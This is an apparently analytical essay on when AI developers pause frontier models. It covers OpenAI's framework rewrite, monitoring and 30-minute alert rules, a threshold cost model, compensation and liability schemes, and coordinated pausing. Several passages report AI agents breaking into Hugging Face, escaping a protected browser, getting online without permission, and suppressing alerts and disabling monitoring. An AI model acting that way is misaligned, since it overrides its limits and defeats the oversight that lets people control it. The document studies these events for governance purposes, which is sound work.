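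OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's requirements apply unless a rival's release gives it grounds to relax them, whereas Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when it has good evidence about its rivals. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk, not by using the exception.

Google DeepMind's framework is one of the twelve that METR lists, and the company's chief executive shares the concern about rivals. Semafor reports that he and Anthropic's chief executive have suggested that no single company can slow down unless regulators get involved.

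Another weakness of the 2025 framework made its Critical threshold less meaningful. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. When Astra came close to that level in August 2026, the company had to develop much of its response while restricting the model.

### An unfinished rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to severe risks. By August 18 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI itself said it would "evolve" the framework to cover both training and deployment.

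By early December, OpenAI had published parts of a new approach but apparently no complete replacement. The most ambitious part is *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the nuclear and aviation industries use.

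If OpenAI adopted this as a firm rule, it would reverse the default for training, because a run would stop unless someone showed a good reason to continue. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and the current guidelines as initial, so it isn't clear how weak the documentation would have to be before a run stopped.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. On November 30 the company also proposed thresholds that all developers would share, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the first is still unspecified. Nobody can yet say whether the rewrite will raise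 or lower OpenAI's own pause threshold.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Developers have acted without firm evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, so avoiding false alarms is not their only aim. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on ASL-3 safeguards although it had substantial doubt about whether its models had crossed the threshold. The next month, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its biological safeguards as its models approached High capability, before it had concluded that any of them had reached it.

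Astra is a stronger case because the response included a pause. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of August 6, after a few days of preliminary results, and announced it the next day. A model meets the Critical threshold for hacking if it either finds and exploits previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

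OpenAI could have waited for the fuller tests it reported on September 1. In those tests, Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts also watched it break out of a protected browser and run commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI didn't change the wording of the threshold between August and September, although a higher threshold would have been convenient.

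"Cannot rule out" is imprecise. Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so the phrase must refer to some probability that the company considers too high. If a developer considers a danger ruled out once its probability is below 5 percent, it will act at 5 percent, which is still 25 times the social threshold in the invented example. OpenAI hasn't published a figure. Its preliminary results were apparently strong, so it may have thought the probability was well above 5 percent.

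The standard also becomes less useful as models improve, as Anthropic's biology tests show. Once every new model passes the available tests, a developer can't rule out danger for any of them, so the standard no longer distinguishes between models. This is tolerable for safeguards, because the developer can leave its filters on, but a pause would have to last until someone invented a better test. A developer might therefore accept this standard for safeguards and reject it for pauses even if the developer had no rivals.

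### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies the same standard to individual incidents. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity.

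For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, which then have 30 minutes to clear the flag or pause the activity. A slow alert followed by a slow review could let the activity run for an hour. Even so, the rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, and a busy team can't keep a run going by delaying its decision.

The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use with tools. OpenAI can still reduce the number of pauses without changing the 30-minute limit, by making the detectors less sensitive or counting fewer boundaries as critical.

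OpenAI has since worked on the automatic shutdown that failed in September. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the work now stops automatically, much like a reactor trip. That decision previously depended on human judgment.

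### Why narrow pauses need less proof

A narrow pause can be worthwhile for a developer at a very low probability of danger. Suppose an alert stops one workload on 10,000 chips for six hours. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, the lost chip time is worth $180,000. If a real breach would cost the developer $100 million, pausing pays once the chance of a breach is about 0.2 percent. The other rows repeat earlier calculations with invented costs:

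| Pause | Cost to the developer if it is false | Cost to the developer if it needed to pause and didn't | Private threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One workload for six hours | $180,000 | $100 million | 0.2% |
| Training for a few weeks | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | 1% |
| Release for a few months | $10 billion | $50 billion | 16.7% |

The same self-interested developer is very cautious in the first row and fairly reckless in the last, even though its attitude to risk hasn't changed. OpenAI could therefore follow the 30-minute rule sincerely and still demand much stronger evidence before holding back a finished model for months.

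This is an argument for giving developers narrower ways to stop. People who can only halt everything will want to be sure first, but if they can isolate one run, they can act on a suspicion and investigate while it is stopped. OpenAI's workload-by-workload restrictions in August worked like this.

Narrowing a pause helps only if the cost falls by more than the protection does. If a narrow pause costs a hundredth as much as a full one but prevents a thousandth as much harm, the danger must be ten times as likely to justify it. Protection could easily fall that far if researchers move the same dangerous work to another model. A developer could also point to dozens of small pauses as evidence of caution without ever considering the large one it needed.

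### Anthropic's August 2026 report

A week after OpenAI restricted Astra, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its own models from February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four risks had risen since the previous report, but that Anthropic rated none of the four above "low". The risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Under the new policy, ratings like these gave Anthropic little reason to pause.

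Anthropic was least sure about automated research, where it kept the rating at "low" but with less confidence than before, because models now scored too close to the maximum on its best tests for the tests to tell them apart. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its products. This made research significantly faster, but Anthropic didn't think AI had doubled its pace.

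Anthropic had already expressed this doubt in February, two weeks before the policy rewrite, when it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the automated research threshold. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The old policy called for much the same analysis if a model did cross the threshold. Because the precaution was a report, Anthropic could easily take it without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

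The contrast with OpenAI doesn't show that Anthropic demanded more proof, because the two companies were looking at different dangers. OpenAI had preliminary results suggesting that Astra could break into well-defended systems, and its agents had already broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic had weaker tests and a general speeding up of research, with no obvious point at which to stop. Anthropic may simply have judged harm less likely.

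Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its filters for known chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of that risk for the worse. No pause threshold or standard of proof, however cautious, would have triggered a response while nobody knew about the gap. Anthropic deserves credit for telling the public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found some of the contents alarming but thought better of the company for disclosing so much voluntarily.

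### Is cost the explanation?

The main decisions of 2025 and 2026 fit the idea that developers demand more proof for more expensive responses:

| Date | What the developer knew | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's models might have crossed a biological threshold | Added ASL-3 safeguards |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's models were approaching a biological threshold | Strengthened safeguards and testing |
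| February 2026 | Anthropic found an automated research threshold hard to rule out | Published a report on sabotage risk |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | Paused training on its latest models for two weeks |
| August 2026 | Astra might have reached Critical hacking ability | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules and slowed its release |
| August 2026 | Anthropic was less sure about automated research | Kept the risk rating at "low" |
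| September 2026 | An OpenAI model had got online without permission | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |

Both broad training pauses followed events that had already occurred, whereas worrying test results led to safeguards, reports and narrower restrictions. Anthropic comes close to describing the same pattern in itself when it notes that it could adopt ASL-3 on its own "at reasonable costs" but might not be able to do so for higher levels.

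Astra is a less clear case. OpenAI held back an important product because of a danger it only suspected, but it released Astra 27 days after the August announcement, and researchers moved much of Astra's computing power to other models. This response cost more than adding a filter would have, but less than a six-month pause.

The pattern doesn't prove that commercial pressure is distorting decisions, because under the cost formula, a developer that cared only about the public would also demand more evidence for more expensive responses. A developer swayed by commercial pressure would differ in how much evidence it required for a given response, but outsiders can't work that out from the decisions alone.

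The type of danger could also explain much of the difference. Developers know how to filter biological questions and isolate a model from the internet, so they have an obvious response when tests raise those concerns. Nobody has an equivalent fix for AI that speeds up its own development. A developer may react more weakly to that danger because it lacks a good response, regardless of what a pause would cost.

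New laws may also have affected the wording. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A company's lawyers may hesitate to let it make an absolute promise in a document that regulators will read, even if the company intends to behave as it did before. Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for their legal obligations, which should reduce this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

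These explanations could all be partly true, and seven decisions by two companies are too few to tell them apart. The most informative case would be a developer facing a pause of several months after a worrying test result, with a close rival and no incident. If it paused anyway, cost would seem to matter less than it now does, but no developer is publicly known to have done so.

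## Would compensation or liability change the threshold?

A developer facing a long pause and a close rival might choose differently if someone else covered part of its loss, or if it expected to pay for more of the harm from continuing. Compensation for false pauses lowers *F*, and liability for missed pauses raises *M*. In the invented example, the developer's *F* was $10 billion and its *M* was $50 billion, so its threshold was 16.7 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for society.

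An $8 billion payment would offset the business lost to rivals and lower the private threshold to 3.8 percent. Lowering it to 0.2 percent would take $9.9 billion, or 99 percent of the developer's loss. Liability alone would not lower it to 0.2 percent either. A developer that had to pay for all $1,000 billion of harm would still count the $8 billion of lost business, so its threshold would be about 1 percent.

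The table applies several arrangements to the earlier batch of 1,000 models, 10 of them dangerous, using the weaker of the two tests.

| Arrangement | Private threshold | Dangerous models released, out of 10 | Society's expected cost per model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 16.7% | 6.9 | $6.9 billion |
| $8 billion for each false pause | 3.8% | 3.8 | $3.9 billion |
| $9.9 billion for each false pause | 0.2% | 0.4 | $1.2 billion |
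| Developer bears up to $300 billion of harm | 3.2% | 3.4 | $3.5 billion |
| Developer bears all $1,000 billion of harm | 1.0% | 1.6 | $1.9 billion |
| $8 billion payment and all the harm | 0.2% | 0.4 | $1.2 billion |

The smaller payment is much better value. If offered $8 billion, the developer pauses about 45 safe models, so the payments average $0.4 billion per model in the batch and reduce society's cost by $3 billion. If offered $9.9 billion, it pauses about 420 safe models. The payments then average $4.2 billion per model, and society's cost falls by only another $2.7 billion. The payments are transfers rather than losses, but their size matters to whoever funds them.

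### Getting paid to pause for nothing

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. A developer that receives $9.9 billion for a false pause that costs it $10 billion loses only $0.1 billion. If the payer overestimates the developer's loss by 2 percent, the developer makes money from pausing. It could also claim compensation for a delay that would have happened anyway, for example because the model was behind schedule.

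Compensation also gives the developer less reason to adopt better tests. Without compensation, moving to the more accurate test in the example saves the developer about $0.2 billion per model. With the $9.9 billion payment, it saves only about $0.03 billion. But full liability raises the saving to about $1.8 billion.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers can limit moral hazard: deductibles, premiums that reflect each client's risk, monitoring, safety conditions and the refusal of bad claims. Deductibles work poorly here because any loss that stays with the developer also raises its threshold. A $2 billion deductible on the $10 billion loss is equivalent to an $8 billion payment, which puts the threshold back at 3.8 percent.

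Verification helps more. An auditor could confirm that a training run had stopped and that a test score was genuine, but not that continuing would have been safe.

The payer could avoid that question by paying for every pause, whether or not it turned out to be necessary. The auditor would then only need to judge whether the evidence justified stopping. In the example, paying $8 billion for every pause lowers the threshold to 3.3 percent, slightly further than paying for false pauses alone. A developer that wanted the money could still abuse this arrangement by choosing a test its model was likely to fail.

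### Insurance for reactors that stop

US reactor owners can insure against long accidental outages through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its customers. Ameren, a Missouri utility, has described the usual terms in its annual reports. Payments start roughly two to three months into an outage and are up to about $4.5 million a week for the first year, then lower. The first-year maximum is about 70 percent of the weekly sales a typical reactor would lose at the power price assumed earlier.

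The waiting period excludes nearly every false trip, because unplanned outages last only a few days on average. Owners therefore bear the whole cost of these trips, and the scheme provides no evidence about how compensation would affect a setpoint. Because the scheme insures against accidents, an owner that shut down a healthy reactor out of caution might not qualify however long the outage lasted.

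In the power industry, traditional business interruption policies have waiting periods of 60 to 120 days, depending on the type of plant, according to *Grid Operations and Outage Coverage* from AEGIS, which insures utilities. A 60-day wait would have excluded both of OpenAI's training pauses in 2026. If the $10 billion loss in the example built up evenly over a 90-day release pause, a 60-day wait would leave the developer with $6.7 billion of it and lower the developer's threshold only to about 12 percent.

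AEGIS also sells outage cover with no waiting period. The customer chooses the price, the deductible and the length of cover, and the insurer calculates the payment from public data without sending anyone to assess the claim. An AI version could pay a fixed amount for each day of a pause, which would avoid arguments about how many customers the developer had lost. But the fixed amount might be well above or below the real loss, and a developer would be most eager to pause when the payment exceeded the loss.

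### Paying farmers for the birds they lose

The closest working model of compensation for a precautionary shutdown may be the one used for US poultry farms. When a dangerous strain of avian flu reaches a farm, the government orders the destruction of infected and exposed birds. APHIS, the Department of Agriculture's animal health agency, pays the owner the birds' market value at the time. It doesn't have to work out which exposed birds would have stayed healthy, so it avoids having to identify false alarms.

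Which birds the government pays for also affects when farmers report. It pays for birds it destroys, not for those the virus has already killed. Because the virus kills quickly, a farmer who waits to see whether the flock recovers will probably have fewer live birds to be paid for, so the rule should encourage early reporting. An AI scheme could copy this by paying more to a developer that reported a worrying result at once than to one that reported it after an incident.

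The payments have also shown how hard moral hazard is to control. The history comes from the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024):

| Period | What a farm needed in order to be paid |
| --- | --- |
| 2014–15 outbreak | No plan for keeping the disease out |
| From 2016 | A statement that it had a plan and was following it |
| From 2018 | An audit of the plan and its paperwork every two years |
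| From December 2024 | A visual inspection, if the farm had already been infected or was bringing birds into a buffer zone around an infected farm |

Despite the paper audits, 67 commercial farms were infected at least twice in the outbreak that began in 2022, and 19 of them at least three times. By November 2024, APHIS had paid about $227 million in compensation to farms with repeat infections. The agency wanted the 2024 rule to reduce the risk that farmers would neglect precautions because they expected to be paid anyway.

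These figures don't show how many farmers had been careless. Wild birds were the main source of infection, and the agency accepts that reinfection can happen on a farm that does everything right. The evidence for inspections is also limited. Among previously infected farms that volunteered for an audit, none caught the virus again within 180 days of the audit and restocking, but farms that volunteer were probably more careful already.

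An auditor who only read an AI developer's safety framework could make the same mistake as one who only read a poultry farm's biosecurity plan. A payer would need to see the tests and safeguards in use. APHIS also refuses to pay for later infections in the same outbreak if a farm doesn't make the corrections its auditors recommend. Under a similar rule for AI, a payer could refuse to compensate a developer twice for pauses caused by the same unfixed flaw.

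The payments would cover very different losses. APHIS can look up the market value of a hen, but a six-month delay to an AI model has no market price, and most of the developer's loss would come from customers who went elsewhere.

### Who would pay for an AI pause?

Proposals to compensate AI developers for pausing seem to be rare. Recent work on AI insurance mostly deals with the harm AI causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that leading developers form a mutual to insure each other against catastrophes, with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) as a precedent. It also cites the layered insurance for US nuclear accidents, in which ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, reactor owners together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government stands behind them.

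A commercial insurer would have trouble covering pauses, because insurance suits rare losses. In the example, false pauses would be so common that a fair premium for $9.9 billion of cover would be about $4.2 billion per model, which is closer to paying in installments than to insurance. The insurer would also take over the developer's reason to avoid false pauses, so it would probably argue for a higher threshold unless it had to pay for missed pauses too.

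Rivals are in some ways the natural payers, since they gain the $8 billion in business. A levy on them would return it without costing society much. But they would have a strong incentive to claim the pause was unnecessary or that they had won the customers on merit. A mutual insurer might reduce this conflict. If its members also had to pay when one of them caused a catastrophe, they would have some reason to want a member with a dangerous model to stop.

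Taxpayers could pay instead, since the public gets most of the benefit when a pause prevents a disaster. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that the US terrorism insurance program, which they call a straight subsidy, seems to have created moral hazard. Voters might also object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies billions of dollars for not releasing a product, especially if most of the pauses turned out to be responses to false alarms.

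### Liability runs out at bankruptcy

Liability costs taxpayers less, but a company can't pay more than it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in 1986, and Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* applies his analysis to AI. A developer with less than $1 trillion in assets might be able to release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Even if the developer is liable for any harm it causes, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release.

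Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, which makes a developer liable for harm regardless of fault. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care may owe nothing, so it has a reason to choose the safer release even when it couldn't pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would discourage releases that benefit many people who never pay the developer. In terms of the formula, a developer that bears all of *M* but only part of *F* would pause too readily.

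Negligence liability may do little to encourage pauses, though. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability, points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that an injured person has to identify a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take. Under current US law, he writes, not building or deploying the system doesn't count as one. A court might see a short delay to finish testing differently. Ramakrishnan describes a suit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, in which the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch ahead of Google.

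The limit on assets matters more for some developers than for others. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, considers which developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid that easily, while many AI startups would probably have gone bankrupt. OpenAI was hard to classify because it had little cash but could perhaps have raised more. Trout concluded that the race for market share and founders' optimism probably distort decisions more than the inability to pay damages, which Trout had expected to be the main problem.

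That conclusion depends on the $20 billion. If the harm were $1,000 billion, even a company able to pay $300 billion would have a threshold of 3.2 percent, 16 times the social threshold. A developer that also bought $20 billion of liability insurance would make more money available to victims, but it would bear less of the harm itself unless the insurer monitored the developer closely.

Insurers may not be good at encouraging safety. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how cyber insurers relied on questionnaires, lacked data on which defenses worked and set most premiums by revenue or industry. Clients who improved their security often saved little. Insurers also brought in lawyers soon after a breach to keep information out of later lawsuits, which reduced liability without making another breach less likely. Trout is more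 hopeful about a specialized mutual insurer that covers only a few large developers, and only for catastrophes, but thinks governments would have to require the insurance.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes addressing the bankruptcy problem by charging developers before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that reveal a risk of much larger harm. If an AI system caused an accident that the developer could pay for, the court would add a charge for the disaster that the same behavior might have caused.

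Suppose a developer could pay only $50 billion of a $1,000 billion catastrophe, and that 20 near misses happen for every catastrophe. Charging it $47.5 billion for each near miss would make up the missing $950 billion on average. That is an enormous penalty for an accident that might have done a few million dollars of damage, but a large developer could perhaps survive one. If only two near misses happened for every catastrophe, the charge would have to be $475 billion, which would bankrupt the developer.

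Weil accepts this limit. In the comments on his summary, he says the framework wouldn't work very well if decision-makers expect warning shots to be rare. Prompted by another commenter, he also concedes that developers might work to eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. He would therefore base damages largely on whether preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the larger risk. A court would need to know how closely the risk of small accidents is related to the risk of catastrophe, and nobody has good data on that.

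The legal obstacles are also considerable. US punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow this. His proposal also includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer to cover a model before training or releasing it, even if the developer's leaders thought a catastrophe was very unlikely.

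Other scholars expect less from the courts. Ramakrishnan and two coauthors see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, a view Weil (2024) responds to in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Ramakrishnan's later article adds that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. This would be especially damaging for pauses, because a developer that doesn't run a test never gets a score above its threshold and has no record of having known about the danger.

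### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. This comes close to accusing OpenAI of failing to pause internal use when it should have. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

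Each fixed penalty is tiny compared with the $10 billion cost of a false pause in the example. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. To reach $10 billion, the court would have to find 2 million violations by each. The court might count violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled, so the total is hard to predict.

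The other remedies could matter much more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he is challenging, and he wants a judge to order the company to end what he calls a public nuisance. Such an order could restrict testing or require stronger safeguards before it, so OpenAI might have to pause internal use even if it thought pausing wasn't worth the cost.

The suit also shows how liability can affect what developers disclose. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its report that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers might publish less in response. But the state also complains that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, so disclosing less carries legal risk too. It would be better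 for developers to respond by stopping earlier, but they may just keep fewer written records.

No court has yet ruled on these claims. Both of OpenAI's training pauses came before the suit and didn't prevent it, though a judge could still consider them when deciding remedies. California's SB 53 won't add much pressure, because it caps penalties at $1 million even for a major incident, as Schwarcz and Wolff note, and a false pause in the example costs the developer 10,000 times as much.

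### Can money replace a lost lead?

All these calculations assume that a developer would accept $8 billion in exchange for $8 billion of lost business, but it might not. Some developers believe that the first company to build very powerful AI will have a lasting advantage, in which case no realistic payment would make up for coming second. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents. If that's right, neither compensation nor liability would move the threshold as far as the formula implies.

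Cash can still protect some of what a paused developer would lose. The developer could use it to pay researchers to stay, which matters in California, where companies can't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. But the developer could also spend the money on chips, and restarting with more computing power could undo part of the pause, as in Gan's model.

Rivals could offer help instead of money. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. If every rival kept a promise like this, a leader that paused would lose no business to them. In the example, its threshold would fall to 3.8 percent, the same as with an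 $8 billion payment, without anyone having to raise the money.

OpenAI's pledge is hard to rely on. The company would decide which projects qualified and work out the details case by case, and it isn't publicly known to have ever invoked the pledge. The pledge also protects only a project that is close to succeeding, so a developer in second or third place that paused would get nothing from it. And assistance meant to give the leader time to stop could instead speed up its research.

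Narrower help may be more practical. Rivals could let the paused developer resell their models for a few months so that its customers didn't have to leave, or lend it engineers and tests to fix the problem sooner. Shortening the pause also reduces the $2 billion that the delay costs the public, which a payment to the developer can't do.

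## Would a pause shared by all developers remove the penalty?

If every leading developer pauses at once, none of them loses customers to a rival that keeps going. In the invented example, a shared pause lowers the developer's threshold from 16.7 to 3.8 percent. But a false pause then harms the public more, because it delays several models instead of one. In 2026 developers and their staff repeatedly called for a way to slow down together, but by early December no binding arrangement was publicly known.

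### The example with five developers

Suppose five developers each have a model ready for release, and a test suggests that one developer's model may be dangerous. If only that developer pauses, a false pause costs it $10 billion, as before. If all five pause, that developer keeps the $8 billion of business and loses only the $2 billion from the delay. But society now loses $2 billion on each of the five models.

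| Who pauses a release | Developer's cost if the pause is false | Private threshold | Society's cost if the pause is false | Social threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One developer | $10 billion | 16.7% | $2 billion | 0.2% |
| All five | $2 billion | 3.8% | $10 billion | 1.0% |

The private threshold falls from about 84 times the social one to about 4 times. Part of that narrowing is not an improvement, because it comes from a shared pause being more expensive for the public. The $10 billion may even be too low, because many customers can use a rival's new model when one developer pauses but have to use old models when all five do.

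The remaining gap comes from harm that the developer doesn't bear. Anthropic has warned investors about such harm, conceding in its filing for a stock market listing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Making the developer liable for all $1,000 billion would more than close the gap. A developer that could make all five pause would then count its own $2 billion loss but ignore the $8 billion its rivals lose, so it would pause at 0.2 percent when society would prefer 1 percent.

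A shared pause has a second advantage if the danger doesn't come from one company's model. In the earlier variation where rivals would cause 90 percent of the harm anyway, a shared pause prevents their share too. The developer's threshold then falls from 67 to 3.8 percent, and society's falls from 2 to 1 percent. This is the best case for a shared pause, and it applies mainly to dangers that grow with the general pace of research.

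### When only one model is dangerous

If the danger lies in one developer's model, stopping the other four costs $8 billion and prevents no harm. A shared pause could still be worth that cost if the first developer would otherwise refuse to stop. With the weaker test from the earlier batch of 1,000 models, a developer acting alone with a threshold of 16.7 percent costs society $6.9 billion per model. If every alarm stops all five developers and the threshold is 3.8 percent, the cost is about $4.3 billion. Paying the developer $8 billion for each false pause lowers the cost to $3.9 billion, because the other four can keep working.

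Developers could get much of the same benefit by agreeing on a common threshold and stopping only the company that crosses it. When one company pauses, its four rivals gain an average of $2 billion each. If all five pause equally often, these gains cancel out the losses over time, leaving each company with the $2 billion cost of its own delay. But a company facing its first alarm loses $8 billion now in return for gains that may never come, so it has a strong incentive to leave the agreement then. OpenAI's November proposal for shared thresholds could work like this, but only if something held the developers to it.

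### Why rivals cut corners

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled the pressure on competing developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's skill is a matter of luck, but it chooses its level of safety, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

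A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. That is worth about *s* − *d* to the runner-up, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as:

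*s* ≤ *d* / *e*

The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps it in front, which is *d*/*e*, capped at 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), its safety level equals its lead, *d*.

An extra team usually makes things worse, because with more teams the top two tend to be closer together. Information also increases the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster at full enmity if skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2:

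| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

When two teams know nothing about their relative positions, neither can tell whether it needs to take risks to win, and skill matters enough that both work safely. If they can see that they are nearly level, both cut corners on safety. A team that can see it has a large lead doesn't need to, but those cases don't offset the added risk in close races. This complicates a shared pause, because developers would have to reveal a lot about their models to prove that they had stopped. If the pause then collapsed, they would resume racing with a better idea of how close they were.

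The results depend heavily on the assumptions. When teams care little about losing and know only their own skill, adding a team can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be more skilled. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) modeled a race over many rounds and found that private and public interests conflict only under certain combinations of speed and risk. When the finish was far off, society was sometimes better off if developers took more risks.

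Full enmity is also an extreme assumption. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argues that people use the arms race comparison too readily, because a company gains nothing by winning a race that is likely to kill its own staff. In the model, halving the enmity doubles the safety that a given lead can support. Persuading developers that the danger is real might therefore achieve some of what a treaty would, though a developer that thinks its rivals are reckless could instead conclude that it should race.

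### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed scheme for AI companies comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers, or someone they appoint, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
4. The first developer contains the model, investigates it and adds safeguards. The others do the same where appropriate.
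5. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The pause covers training and release. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on sale and stop publishing related research. That makes it much more expensive than either of OpenAI's training pauses. Alaga and Schuett accept that a pause this intrusive should be rare and that its trigger should therefore be very high. They also want to avoid missing dangerous models, but they don't settle how to balance that risk against the risk of false alarms.

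There are four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has control:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
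| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, since a single developer that ignores it might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract would be stronger, but courts in many countries rarely force a company to do what it promised, so a developer could refuse to pause and pay the penalty. In the example, a penalty well below $8 billion might not deter the developer. Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising, because one organization would apply the same tests to everyone and developers could plausibly agree to it.

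In the voluntary version, the rivals will probably want to resume before the developer whose model failed does, and most of the benefit of a shared pause could then disappear. If the rivals restart early enough to win half of the $8 billion, a false pause costs the first developer $6 billion, and its threshold goes back up to 10.7 percent. An auditor that controlled the restart could prevent this, but it would have to keep four companies idle after their own models had passed.

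### An agreement that may be illegal

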